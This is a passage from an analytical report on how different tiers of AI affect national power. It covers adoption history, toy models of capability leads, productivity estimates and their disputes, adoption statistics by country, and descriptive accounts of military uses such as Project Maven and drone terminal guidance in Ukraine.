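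Their evidence is the history of electricity. Industrial generators appeared in the 1870s, but their full effect on manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s. Replacing a factory's steam engine with one big electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit. Militaries adopted electricity just as gradually and for scattered uses, including harbour searchlights, electric firing of naval guns, telephones, and eventually the interception of enemy radio. By 1914, about half the ships in the British battle fleet could fire their guns together from one central control.

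Russia was the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but it still fell behind because its electrical industry was too weak to support other uses of electricity. Ding and Dafoe calculate that Russian electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Imperial Russia was behind Britain in many ways, so they also compare the adoption of submarines, a technology from the same period with few uses, to isolate the effect of electricity's many uses. This is one historical case, but the argument that an early success matters less than the industry behind it is persuasive. It applies more strongly to a foundation model than to a narrow system, because a foundation model has more potential uses.

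Ding extended the argument to economies in the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He explained in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that a technology has its effect only when it reaches its potential users, who are in almost every sector for a general-purpose technology. The financial historian Sebastian Mallaby similarly said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma* (2026) that the race between the United States and China may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on who puts AI to work across the economy.

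### Illustration: a better system against wider use

An invented example shows how wider adoption can outweigh an early lead. Suppose the benefit a country gets from AI equals its systems' capability multiplied by the share of its economy that uses them. Country A has the world's best systems, with a capability of 1.0, and uses them in 20 percent of its economy, for a benefit of 0.20. Country B's systems have a capability of only 0.7, but it uses them in 60 percent of its economy, for a benefit of 0.42.

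- Country A: 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20
- Country B: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

B gets more than twice the benefit. To match B without better systems, A would have to raise its share from 20 to 42 percent, which means many firms and offices would have to change how they work. B would stay ahead even if its systems were only half as capable as A's.

The example assumes that a system with 0.7 of the capability is worth 0.7 as much in every sector. That is reasonable for drafting letters or scheduling lorries, but not for tasks with a threshold. A system that is 70 percent of the way to breaking a cipher can't decrypt any messages, and a country needs only one working system to read its rival's. For uses like these, A's lead is worth more than the example's multiplication gives, and B's wide adoption is irrelevant. Ding's argument is therefore strongest for economic power, and weakest for the few military and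 intelligence uses in which having the best system decides the outcome.

### Where the effects reach a state's power

*Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan for Harvard's Belfer Center, sorts the effects of AI into military, information and economic superiority. These categories overlap, but they help to separate the tiers. A narrow targeting system mostly affects the military balance. A generative model acts most directly on information. A foundation model can affect all three, which makes its total effect harder to predict.

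*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory (2026)* argues that AI affects the sources of a state's strength and should not be counted as a separate one. Power transition theory studies what happens when a rising state approaches the strength of the leading one, and it traces that strength to population, economy and political capacity. On this view, AI can change how fast one country gains on another by affecting these sources.

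Pruet and colleagues studied broad systems that can plan and reason, leaving out narrow tools such as image recognition. Their paper draws on interviews with senior American security officials and experts, and describes three ways broad systems could change relations between states.

A system's tier can affect deterrence and the ability to use force. The paper gives the example of undersea sensing. If AI made research in this field ten times faster from 2030, then by 2040 navies would face progress that would otherwise have taken a century. The last of the twelve missile submarines the United States plans to build would not yet have made its first deployment. A narrow sonar classifier makes a one-time improvement in detection, while a system that does research changes the rate of improvement. Defence ministries plan their purchases around the old rate.

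AI could also change the resources that national power depends on. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its rival's AI computing capacity could make discoveries at a decisively faster pace. They leave that question open, but they give a reason why a modest difference could have a sudden effect. Many military plans contain traps, moves that look attractive until some later step. If the trouble appears only at the ninth step, a planner that can look ten steps ahead will see it and one that can look eight will not, so the better planner can set traps that the other can't avoid. Pruet and colleagues suggest that governments track how much model output a country can sustain at a given quality and how long it would take to redirect its computers to national purposes in an emergency.

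The third pathway involves technical secrets. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a key, and kept it secret for years until outside researchers found it too. A capable enough AI might likewise rediscover other technical secrets by reasoning, without a spy or a stolen document. It could do so inside a data centre, out of a rival's sight. A state could therefore lose its own secrets more quickly and find it harder to learn its rival's.

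OpenAI sells the kind of system the paper describes, and it has an interest in governments treating computing capacity as a vital national resource. But the paper is more cautious than that interest would suggest. It mainly lists unknowns, and none of its interviewees claimed to be able to predict the outcome. Its description of the pathways is useful even if the effects turn out to be small.

### Illustration: what a six-month lead is worth

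How much a lead matters depends on how capability grows. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one six months behind the other, and let *A* be the capability of a country's best system. The two growth rules below are hypothetical and meant for comparison, not as forecasts.

Under the first rule, capability doubles every eight months. The leader has had six extra months of growth, so it is 2^(6/8), or about 1.7, times as capable as its rival. This ratio stays the same, even after ten years.

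The second rule adds a strong AI feedback loop. Ordinary exponential growth has the form d*A*/d*t* = *kA*, which means that capability grows by a constant percentage each month. If the AI does the research, the percentage itself should rise as the AI improves. The simplest way to write this is d*A*/d*t* = *A*², with the units chosen so that no constant is needed. The solution is

*A* = 1/(*T* − *t*),

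where *T* is the date at which the formula diverges, or runs off to infinity. Nothing real does that, so *T* marks the point by which the formula must have stopped being true. If the leader has *m* months to go until its own *T*, its capability is 1/*m*. The follower has *m* + 6 months to go, so its capability is 1/(*m* + 6). The leader is therefore ahead by a factor of

(*m* + 6)/*m* = 1 + 6/*m*.

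The follower is always six months behind, but the factor grows from 1.25 with 24 months to go to 2 with six months to go and 7 with one month to go.

For most of this period the lead looks small. Until about nine months before the divergence, the factor is below the steady 1.7 of the first rule, so a government that measured only the current gap would get little warning that it was about to widen. Even in this case, the leader has to turn its lead quickly into a working weapon, a blockade of chip supplies or some other action, because the follower will otherwise reach the leader's present level in six months.

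The result depends heavily on the exponent. If growth follows d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*p*, any *p* above 1 eventually produces the runaway lead, while *p* = 1 gives exponential growth. Below 1, research gets harder faster than the AI gets better at it, and the two countries converge. With *p* = ½, if both start from almost nothing, the leader's advantage falls from a factor of about 1.8 after two years to 1.2 after five. Nobody has shown that the real exponent is 2, or that it will stay the same as AI improves.

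Several bottlenecks would break the second rule. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and even a cleverer researcher has to wait when none are free. New chip factories and power stations take years to build. Pruet and colleagues cite a model by the research group Epoch AI in which AI doubles world productivity within three years if AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. Epoch had earlier found that training compute was growing by a factor of four to five each year, and at that rate a 2,500-fold increase takes about five years. Better algorithms could reduce the compute needed, but any new power stations would still take years to build.

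Research also needs reliable feedback. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, but many research decisions, such as which question to pursue, can't be checked quickly. The length of a physical experiment depends on how long the materials or patients take to respond.

Copying would reduce the leader's factor by shortening the follower's delay. If the follower is *d* months behind instead of six, the factor is 1 + *d*/*m*. With six months to go (*m* = 6), a theft of weights that cut the delay from six months to one would reduce the factor from 2 to about 1.2.

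The shape of the curve affects the risk of war as well as the ranking. Pruet and colleagues describe a leading country and one that is permanently behind, which can either wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If gains arrive gradually, the weaker country loses little by waiting and would lose a great deal by attacking. If a decisive advantage arrives abruptly, waiting may look worse than the damage from a war. A government that believes the advantage will arrive abruptly might act on that belief even if it is wrong.

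Horowitz doubted that AGI would bring such an end point. He argued that reaching AGI first would matter only if it locked in economic or military leadership, and he thought it unlikely that one country would get that far ahead before others caught up. He was judging the speed of development before the term "foundation model" was in use, and he treated AGI as outside the article's scope. The bottlenecks described above are a better reason to share his doubt.

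### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the speed of technical progress will. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want to fit the technology around them.

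Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether regulators could speed up trials without making them less safe, whereas many sceptics end the argument at the delay. Their view implies that a country could gain on its rivals by reforming its hospitals, regulators and procurement offices, even if its models were somewhat worse. This fits Ding's account of electricity well.

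They also take the AI feedback loop seriously enough to test for it. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first trial, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, and a different result would count against their position.

Officials who work with armed forces often agree about the delay. Richard Danzig, a former U.S. Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compared the problem to setting a feast before someone whose jaw is wired shut.

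People who expect fast change reply that a superintelligent system would find ways around slow institutions or reorganise them itself. Narayanan and Kapoor had already faced a version of this objection after their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which counted even electricity and the internet as "normal". The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology* answered that the essay is popular because people would like it to be true, and that AI may be different enough to need urgent work on governance and safety. The claim about superintelligence is hard to test because nobody has such a system. It also applies to only one tier, so it gives no reason to expect a narrow or generative system to get past a slow regulator.

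A more practical objection accepts the diagnosis but warns that organisations that reform too fast can destroy controls they later wish they had kept. Neely (2026), a consultant, raises this in a short piece, *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, but still favours reform, because employees will start using the tools anyway and will otherwise use them according to old habits. The objection is stronger for a defence ministry than Neely suggests, because a slow approval process for weapons can be a valuable safeguard in a crisis, even if it can be a nuisance in peacetime.

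Perhaps the most serious objection to Kapoor and colleagues' argument is that some uses of AI need hardly any institutions. Raising national productivity requires millions of people to change how they work, but a government may need only one secret programme with a few hundred staff to break a rival's cipher or find its submarines. Institutions are therefore likely to set the pace of AI's economic effects, but they offer much less protection against a sudden advantage in a narrow military field. A narrow system could produce such an advantage, but so could a general model that is exceptionally good at one thing. Pruet and colleagues regard this "spiky" kind of AI as a separate case between gradual and abrupt progress.

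### Three questions and eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, the U.S. national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the U.S. government, turned these disagreements into a planning tool. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argue that every confident AI policy rests on unstated answers to three questions. Will AI progress towards superintelligence, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", strong at some tasks, weak at others and prone to long plateaus? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard for rivals to copy? Is China racing to the frontier, or planning to imitate and sell cheaply? Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

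| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What the United States would face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | A period alone at the top, and distrust from other countries |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Dangerous systems spreading everywhere |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief lead that others can soon erase |
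| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A long contest in innovation |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable lead, with time to work on safety |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread its systems abroad |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | A contest over sales and standards, as with 5G |

The worlds call for different policies. In World 1 the United States might consider a highly secret crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. In World 7 secrecy would gain it little, and it might do better to give away safe versions of its models so that other countries build on them rather than on Chinese ones. Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and check how badly the policy would fail in the others. They also recommend that intelligence agencies watch for signs that a different world is becoming more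 likely.

Their questions aren't independent, as they partly acknowledge. If the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, they expect China would start racing almost immediately, so World 2 could quickly become World 1. China's choice will also depend on how easy it thinks copying is.

The first two questions correspond to the AI feedback loop and the ease of copying. The third is about a government's intentions, which no property of a system determines. However, the essay combines the feedback loop with superintelligence, which leaves out a case that matters for the four tiers. A system could match people at nearly all cognitive work and still improve slowly because it lacked chips, electricity or experimental results. It would be AGI by most definitions and would have enormous effects on labour and armies, but it would not produce the runaway lead that makes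 World 1 so dangerous.

The same two countries can also be in one world for one tier of AI and in another world for a different tier. Image generators and small language models are easy to copy, and companies compete to sell them everywhere, much as in World 7. The largest frontier models are harder to match because they depend on chips, electricity and experienced staff, which is closer to World 5. A government that based all its AI policy on a single world would get that policy wrong for at least one tier.

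## What does each tier do for a country's productivity?

Narrow AI has cut the cost of single processes, and generative AI speeds up many individual tasks, but economists can't yet clearly separate either effect from other causes in national statistics. Forecasts of how much foundation models will add to annual growth over the next decade range from almost nothing to nearly two percentage points. AGI could add far more, but how much depends mostly on which tasks it still can't do.

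Productivity is output divided by the inputs that produce it. Labour productivity counts only hours of work, while total factor productivity (TFP) also counts capital, such as machines and buildings. For small improvements, economists estimate the effect on a whole economy with a rule called Hulten's theorem:

economy-wide gain ≈ share of the economy that AI affects × average saving there.

### Narrow AI: large savings on small costs

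A narrow system improves one process, so the share in this formula is small. In 2016, DeepMind reported that its machine-learning software had cut the energy needed to cool Google's data centres by up to 40 percent. If cooling were a tenth of a data centre's running costs, that would lower the total by up to 4 percent. Data centres were also a tiny part of any economy. A country would need many such projects, each with its own data and engineers, before the gains appeared in national figures.

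Conversable Economist (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that an office computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American economic growth stayed at about 2 percent a year.

Accounting adds a further delay. Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, describes a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity first dips and later overshoots. Suppose a firm with 100 employees makes 100 units a week, then moves five employees to redesigning its work around a new system. Recorded output falls to about 95 units from the same 100 people, because accountants treat the redesign as an expense. If the five had put up an office building instead, the accounts would have counted the building as output. Years later, the redesign starts to raise output, and because nobody recorded it as capital, productivity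 appears to grow faster than it really does. Syverson and two co-authors found that for earlier technologies the initial dip could last well over a decade.

Data on individual firms avoid some of this but are hard to interpret. In *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026) found that firms using AI tend to be more productive than firms that don't. Part of the difference came from better skills and more digital equipment, so some of these firms would probably have been ahead even without AI.

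### Generative AI: faster tasks and more checking

Researchers can test a generative tool by giving it to some workers and not to others. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases and short reports. The randomly chosen half who could use ChatGPT took 40 percent less time than the others, and graders rated their work 18 percent higher. The tasks were short and self-contained, and chatbots are better suited to such tasks than to work that depends on knowing an employer's history and clients.

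The best-known study of customer support, *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 support agents while their company gave them, group by group, an assistant that suggested replies. Agents who had it resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour. Novices improved most, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work. The rollout was not randomised, so the result assumes that the groups' performance would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

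In programming, the results conflict. In the randomised trial reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), 96 Google engineers did one complex task, and those with AI finished in about 21 percent less time, with a wide margin of error. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their own large projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. Their error is a reason to distrust any estimate of AI's benefits that relies on asking users.

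METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI, and the new developers 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones.

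By then the experiment was failing because some developers did not want to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting problems that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people too. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. The 2025 slowdown was real for those tools and developers, but it is a poor guide to what programmers can do with AI now.

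A faster programmer can still make more work for colleagues. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from the analytics firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual output was up in May 2026, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. Counting code therefore overstates the benefit. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) found that developers worldwide uploaded code changes to GitHub 78 percent more often than a year earlier, but this doesn't mean they produced 78 percent more useful software.

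In a European Central Bank (ECB) survey covering 11 euro area countries, 52 percent of workers used AI in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). The median user reported saving three hours a week, or about 7.7 percent of working time. Only 48.8 percent of workers both used AI and saved time, so the average saving across all workers was about 3.8 percent of working hours. Writing or debugging code saved the most time, at almost eight hours a week, but only about 8 percent of workers used AI for it. The ECB's economists add that saved time raises productivity only if people use it to produce something.

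### Foundation models: from tasks to whole economies

One foundation model can serve banks, hospitals and ministries, so the share of the economy in Hulten's formula becomes much larger. Economists disagree about how much larger, and about how much productivity rises in each task.

The economist Daron Acemoglu produced the standard low estimate in 2024. He started from research suggesting that AI could replace or assist people in nearly 20 percent of tasks in the U.S. economy. According to MIT Sloan, he judged that using AI would be profitable in only about a quarter of these tasks, because in the rest the costs of introducing it might exceed the benefits. That left 4.6 percent of tasks. Early trials suggested an average productivity gain of about 14 percent. Multiplying these two percentages gives a TFP gain of about 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.06 percent a year, as Acemoglu explained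 in Fortune (2024).

At the other end, Anthropic estimated in January 2026 that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Anthropic's assumptions with Acemoglu's. Both assume that AI affects close to a fifth of wages. Acemoglu took the gain per task from experiments in 2022 and 2023, in which people worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI. Anthropic estimated a speedup of 9 to 12 times from conversations with its model Claude in late 2025. Anthropic also left out the profitability test, reasoning that people wouldn't use Claude for a task if it weren't worthwhile.

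A rough calculation shows how much each of these differences matters. In Acemoglu's figures, AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks and saves 14 percent on each, for a gain of about 0.6 percent over ten years. Without his profitability test, the share of tasks rises to 20 percent and the gain to 2.8 percent. If each task also takes a tenth of the time, a saving of 90 percent, the gain is 18 percent, close to Anthropic's result. The assumed speed of each task therefore matters even more than profitability.

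Several estimates fall in between, including one by OECD economists, summarised in Conversable Economist (2025), and one from the Penn Wharton budget group at the University of Pennsylvania, listed in Cunningham (2025).

| Estimate | Percentage points added per year | Economy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.06 (TFP) | United States | Fortune |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 | United States | Cunningham |
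| OECD economists, 2025 | 0.3 to 0.7 (TFP) | United States | Conversable Economist |
| ECB, 2026 | 0.35 | Euro area | Cyprus Mail |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 1.8, or 0.7 to 1.2 after adjustments | United States | *AI Economics* |

The rows are not perfectly comparable because a gain in TFP usually comes with a somewhat larger gain in labour productivity. In an earlier OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, an extra 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth corresponded to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. Even the middle of this range would be important, since labour productivity in the G7 economies grew by an average of only 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, according to a newer OECD study cited by Conversable Economist (2026).

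Neither extreme looks right. Acemoglu's trials tested models that are now several generations old. Anthropic sells the product it measured, its data come from tasks that people chose to bring to Claude, and no control group did the same work without it. Acemoglu has not moved towards the optimists, however. In June 2026 he put the gain at about 0.55 percent over a decade, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He objects that most studies test easy, well-defined tasks, which are not typical of the economy, and he thinks very large gains would need something close to AGI.

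American productivity statistics might already show an effect from AI. Syverson calculates that labour productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. But the acceleration began before ChatGPT existed, when investment in AI was still small, so AI can't have been the only cause. Productivity growth sped up more in industries that use more AI, though the relationship is weak enough to be chance. That result depends heavily on retail, which uses little AI but became far more productive.

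Economists disagree about productivity growth even for a single year. Brynjolfsson put it at roughly 2.7 percent in 2025 and wrote that the United States was entering a "harvest phase", according to Fortune (2026). *The Economist* estimated about 1.9 percent, slightly below the long-run average, in an article that The Nightly ran as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors surveyed 6,000 company executives through central banks, according to Markus' Academy (2026), an economics seminar series at Princeton. About 70 percent of the firms used AI. The executives reported little impact on productivity over the previous three years, but expected AI to double productivity growth over the next three.

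In the long run, science is probably where a general tool could matter most, because discoveries raise productivity everywhere else. But if AI makes hypotheses easier to generate, testing them becomes the slow step, and a laboratory with twice as many ideas and the same equipment won't make twice as many discoveries. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes validation as the new bottleneck in science.

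### AGI and the slowest remaining task

In an ordinary economy, each additional machine adds less than the one before, because there are only so many people to run them. If AI could do those people's jobs, a country could add workers by building computers. In the simplest model, output is *Y* = *BK*, where *K* is the stock of machines, including computers, and *B* is the output from each unit of it. If a country invests a share *s* of its output and a share δ of its machines wears out each year, then

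growth rate = *sB* − δ.

With *s* = 24 percent, *B* = ⅓ and δ = 5 percent, the economy grows by 3 percent a year indefinitely, even without new inventions. If inventions doubled *B*, growth would rise to 11 percent.

AI that does research could keep raising *B*. Most growth theory ties the flow of new ideas to the number of researchers, and so to the size of the population. With AGI, the number of researchers would depend on computing power, and a richer economy could buy more of it. In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled the automation of both goods production and research. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), they found that growth depends on how well AI can replace human work, on bottlenecks, and on how new ideas are made. Under favourable assumptions, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

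The main objection is that the tasks left to people limit output. Suppose ten workers each do one of ten steps in making a product, and together they finish one unit an hour. Machines then take over nine of the steps at unlimited speed. If all ten workers move to the last step, they finish ten units an hour. Better machines on the first nine steps can't raise output beyond that, but a machine for the tenth step would remove the limit.

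*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the general form of this ceiling for AI research. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and human researchers supply an amount *L* of labour, then even unlimited computing power can't raise research capacity above

*L*(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Here σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another, and the ceiling exists only if σ is below 1. In the ten-step example σ is zero, so automating 90 percent of the tasks multiplies capacity by at most 10. With σ = ½, the ceiling is 100. Automating 99 percent of the tasks raises these ceilings to 100 and 10,000. Ceilings that high would still allow enormous changes. But reaching them takes a large supply of automated researchers, so a country would need plenty of chips and AI that is both capable and efficient.

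Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tested the objection on American history. For a given task, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people, so the economy gains whenever a task passes from people to machines. This accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future* (2026). But the tasks that people still do improve slowly and hold back the rest. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, output is only 4 percent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion perhaps becomes visible some time after 2100, according to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds that growth speeds up only once AI has taken over the vast majority of these "weak links".

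The simulations depend heavily on how fast automation proceeds. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, in which everything improves at the pace of computer chips, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor (2026) expects at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than they assume. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. Past technologies are a weak guide, since none took over most cognitive work within a few years, as AGI might.

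Physical work is a harder limit to overcome. An AGI that does only cognitive work could design a power station but not build one. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that people keep an economic role if even one essential physical task remains impossible to automate, however much computing power there is. Robots capable of such tasks would weaken this argument.

Checking AI's work could be the last bottleneck even in office work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human verification will limit growth more than the cost of automation. Programmers are spending more time on code review, which is consistent with this. An AGI that could reliably check its own work would remove much of the verification cost, but only once people trusted it.

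Most economists expect nothing close to explosive growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each of five groups, including economists and employees of AI companies, expected U.S. growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with a medium-term baseline of 2.0 percent from government and private forecasters. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that they expected growth of only 3.5 percent in 2050 even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has projected growth of 10 to 20 percent a year.

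### When does productivity become national power?

A state gains power from productivity when it can tax or redirect the extra output, and when its rivals gain less. Syverson calculates that growth of 2.2 percent instead of 1.5 percent would make GDP per person 7 percent higher after ten years. A country that kept spending 3 percent of GDP on its armed forces could then spend more on them, by about 0.2 percent of today's GDP. If its rival's economy sped up equally, the balance between them would not change. But if AI added 1.8 percentage points to one country's annual growth (Anthropic's estimate) and only 0.06 to its rival's (Acemoglu's), the first country's output would rise about 19 percent relative to the second's in a decade.

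Such a difference would require one country to use AI far more effectively than the other, so adoption rates are worth watching, given Ding's argument about wide use. Microsoft publishes the broadest comparison, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The estimates use anonymous data from Windows devices, adjusted for other devices and internet access. Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* and IT之家's *微软报告* (2026) report the results for the second quarter of 2026.

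| | First quarter 2026 (%) | Second quarter 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 63.4 | 64.3 |
| South Korea | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| United States | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| Japan | 22.5 | 24.7 |
| World | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| Global North | 27.5 | 28.8 |
| Global South | 15.4 | 16.2 |

The United States, which has most of the leading developers, ranks only 21st in AI adoption. The adoption gap between the Global North and South grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. Microsoft attributes the gap to the South's poorer access to electricity, the internet and digital skills. But better models can raise adoption in many countries at once. Microsoft links the rapid growth in Japan and South Korea partly to models that handle their languages better, which neither country had to develop itself.

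Microsoft estimated that 15.4 percent of working-age adults in China used generative AI in the first half of 2025, compared with 26.3 percent in the United States, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). China's figure is old and uncertain. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft has limited data from parts of the country. Counting chatbot users also leaves out the narrow systems in factories, and Acemoglu thinks China is ahead of the United States in using AI in manufacturing, robotics and commerce.

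A user count also gives the same weight to someone who asks for a recipe once a month and an engineer who works with AI all day. Very few euro area firms use AI intensively, according to the ECB, although intensive use is more likely to raise productivity. Surveys of firms can also disagree widely. Davis et al. note that a U.S. Census Bureau survey found about 9 percent of American firms using AI in 2024, while a paid online survey of executives gave a figure almost ten times as high. The OECD economists expect larger gains in the United States than in Britain or France, which both have a higher share of users. Microsoft's ranking is therefore probably a poor forecast of economic power.

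Who profits from AI depends more on who owns it than on who uses it. If a bank saves $10 million with a foreign model and pays $3 million for it, the bank's country keeps $7 million of the benefit. The other $3 million goes to the model's developer, which passes much of it on to cloud companies and chipmakers. The largest of these companies are American, and chipmakers have so far earned the clearest profits. Acemoglu complains that ownership of the big AI companies is highly concentrated, so even within the United States the profits reach relatively few people.

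AGI would make ownership of computers and other capital matter much more. In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* summarises, total wages stay at or above their pre-AGI level, but labour's share of income approaches zero as computing power grows. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers earn 60. If AGI raises output to 1,000 and wages stay at 60, labour's share falls to 6 percent, and the owners of capital receive almost everything else. A government that relies on taxing wages would gain little from AGI. If foreigners owned the computers, much of the new income would go abroad unless the government found a way to tax it.

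## What does each tier add to military and cyber power?

Narrow AI makes particular military jobs faster or cheaper, such as finding a tank in a video or steering a drone through the last few hundred metres of its flight. Generative and foundation models help with the reading, writing and planning that take up most of headquarters staff's day, so one model can serve an entire force. In cyber operations, a general-purpose model that finds software flaws can help either defenders or attackers. No army has a system that could replace its staff officers altogether, so AGI's military effects are still debated.

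The evidence is uneven. Most of the published numbers come from officials, manufacturers or anonymous soldiers, and armies seldom release error rates.

### Image recognition in Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Maven's models drew boxes around vehicles, buildings and people in the footage, and an analyst then decided what each box contained and whether it mattered.

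Katrina Manson (2024), in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, gave some of the few published accuracy figures. Analysts in the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, and less than 30 percent in snow. The corps's targeting officer still said that with Maven he could approve 80 targets in an hour instead of 30. A less accurate system can save time if it searches all the footage first and people check what it finds. It doesn't help with the tanks it misses, because it doesn't mark them for analysts to check.

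Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) compares the corps's later exercises with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the exercises, about 20 people using Maven did roughly the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in Iraq. Image recognition can't account for all of this difference, because exercises are easier than war and Maven by then also combined databases, maps and messages from many sources.

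### Final-approach guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia both use large numbers of small explosive drones, which pilots steer by watching video from an onboard camera. The radio link is often weakest near the target, because hills and buildings block the signal when the drone flies low and enemy jammers are close. With final-approach guidance, the pilot marks a target while the link still works. Software then tracks it on camera and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails. A person still chooses the target, and the software only has to track one object for a few seconds.

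*Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, 2025) estimates that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Kateryna Bondar, 2025) reports that autonomous guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and units probably use the autonomously guided drones in more favourable conditions.

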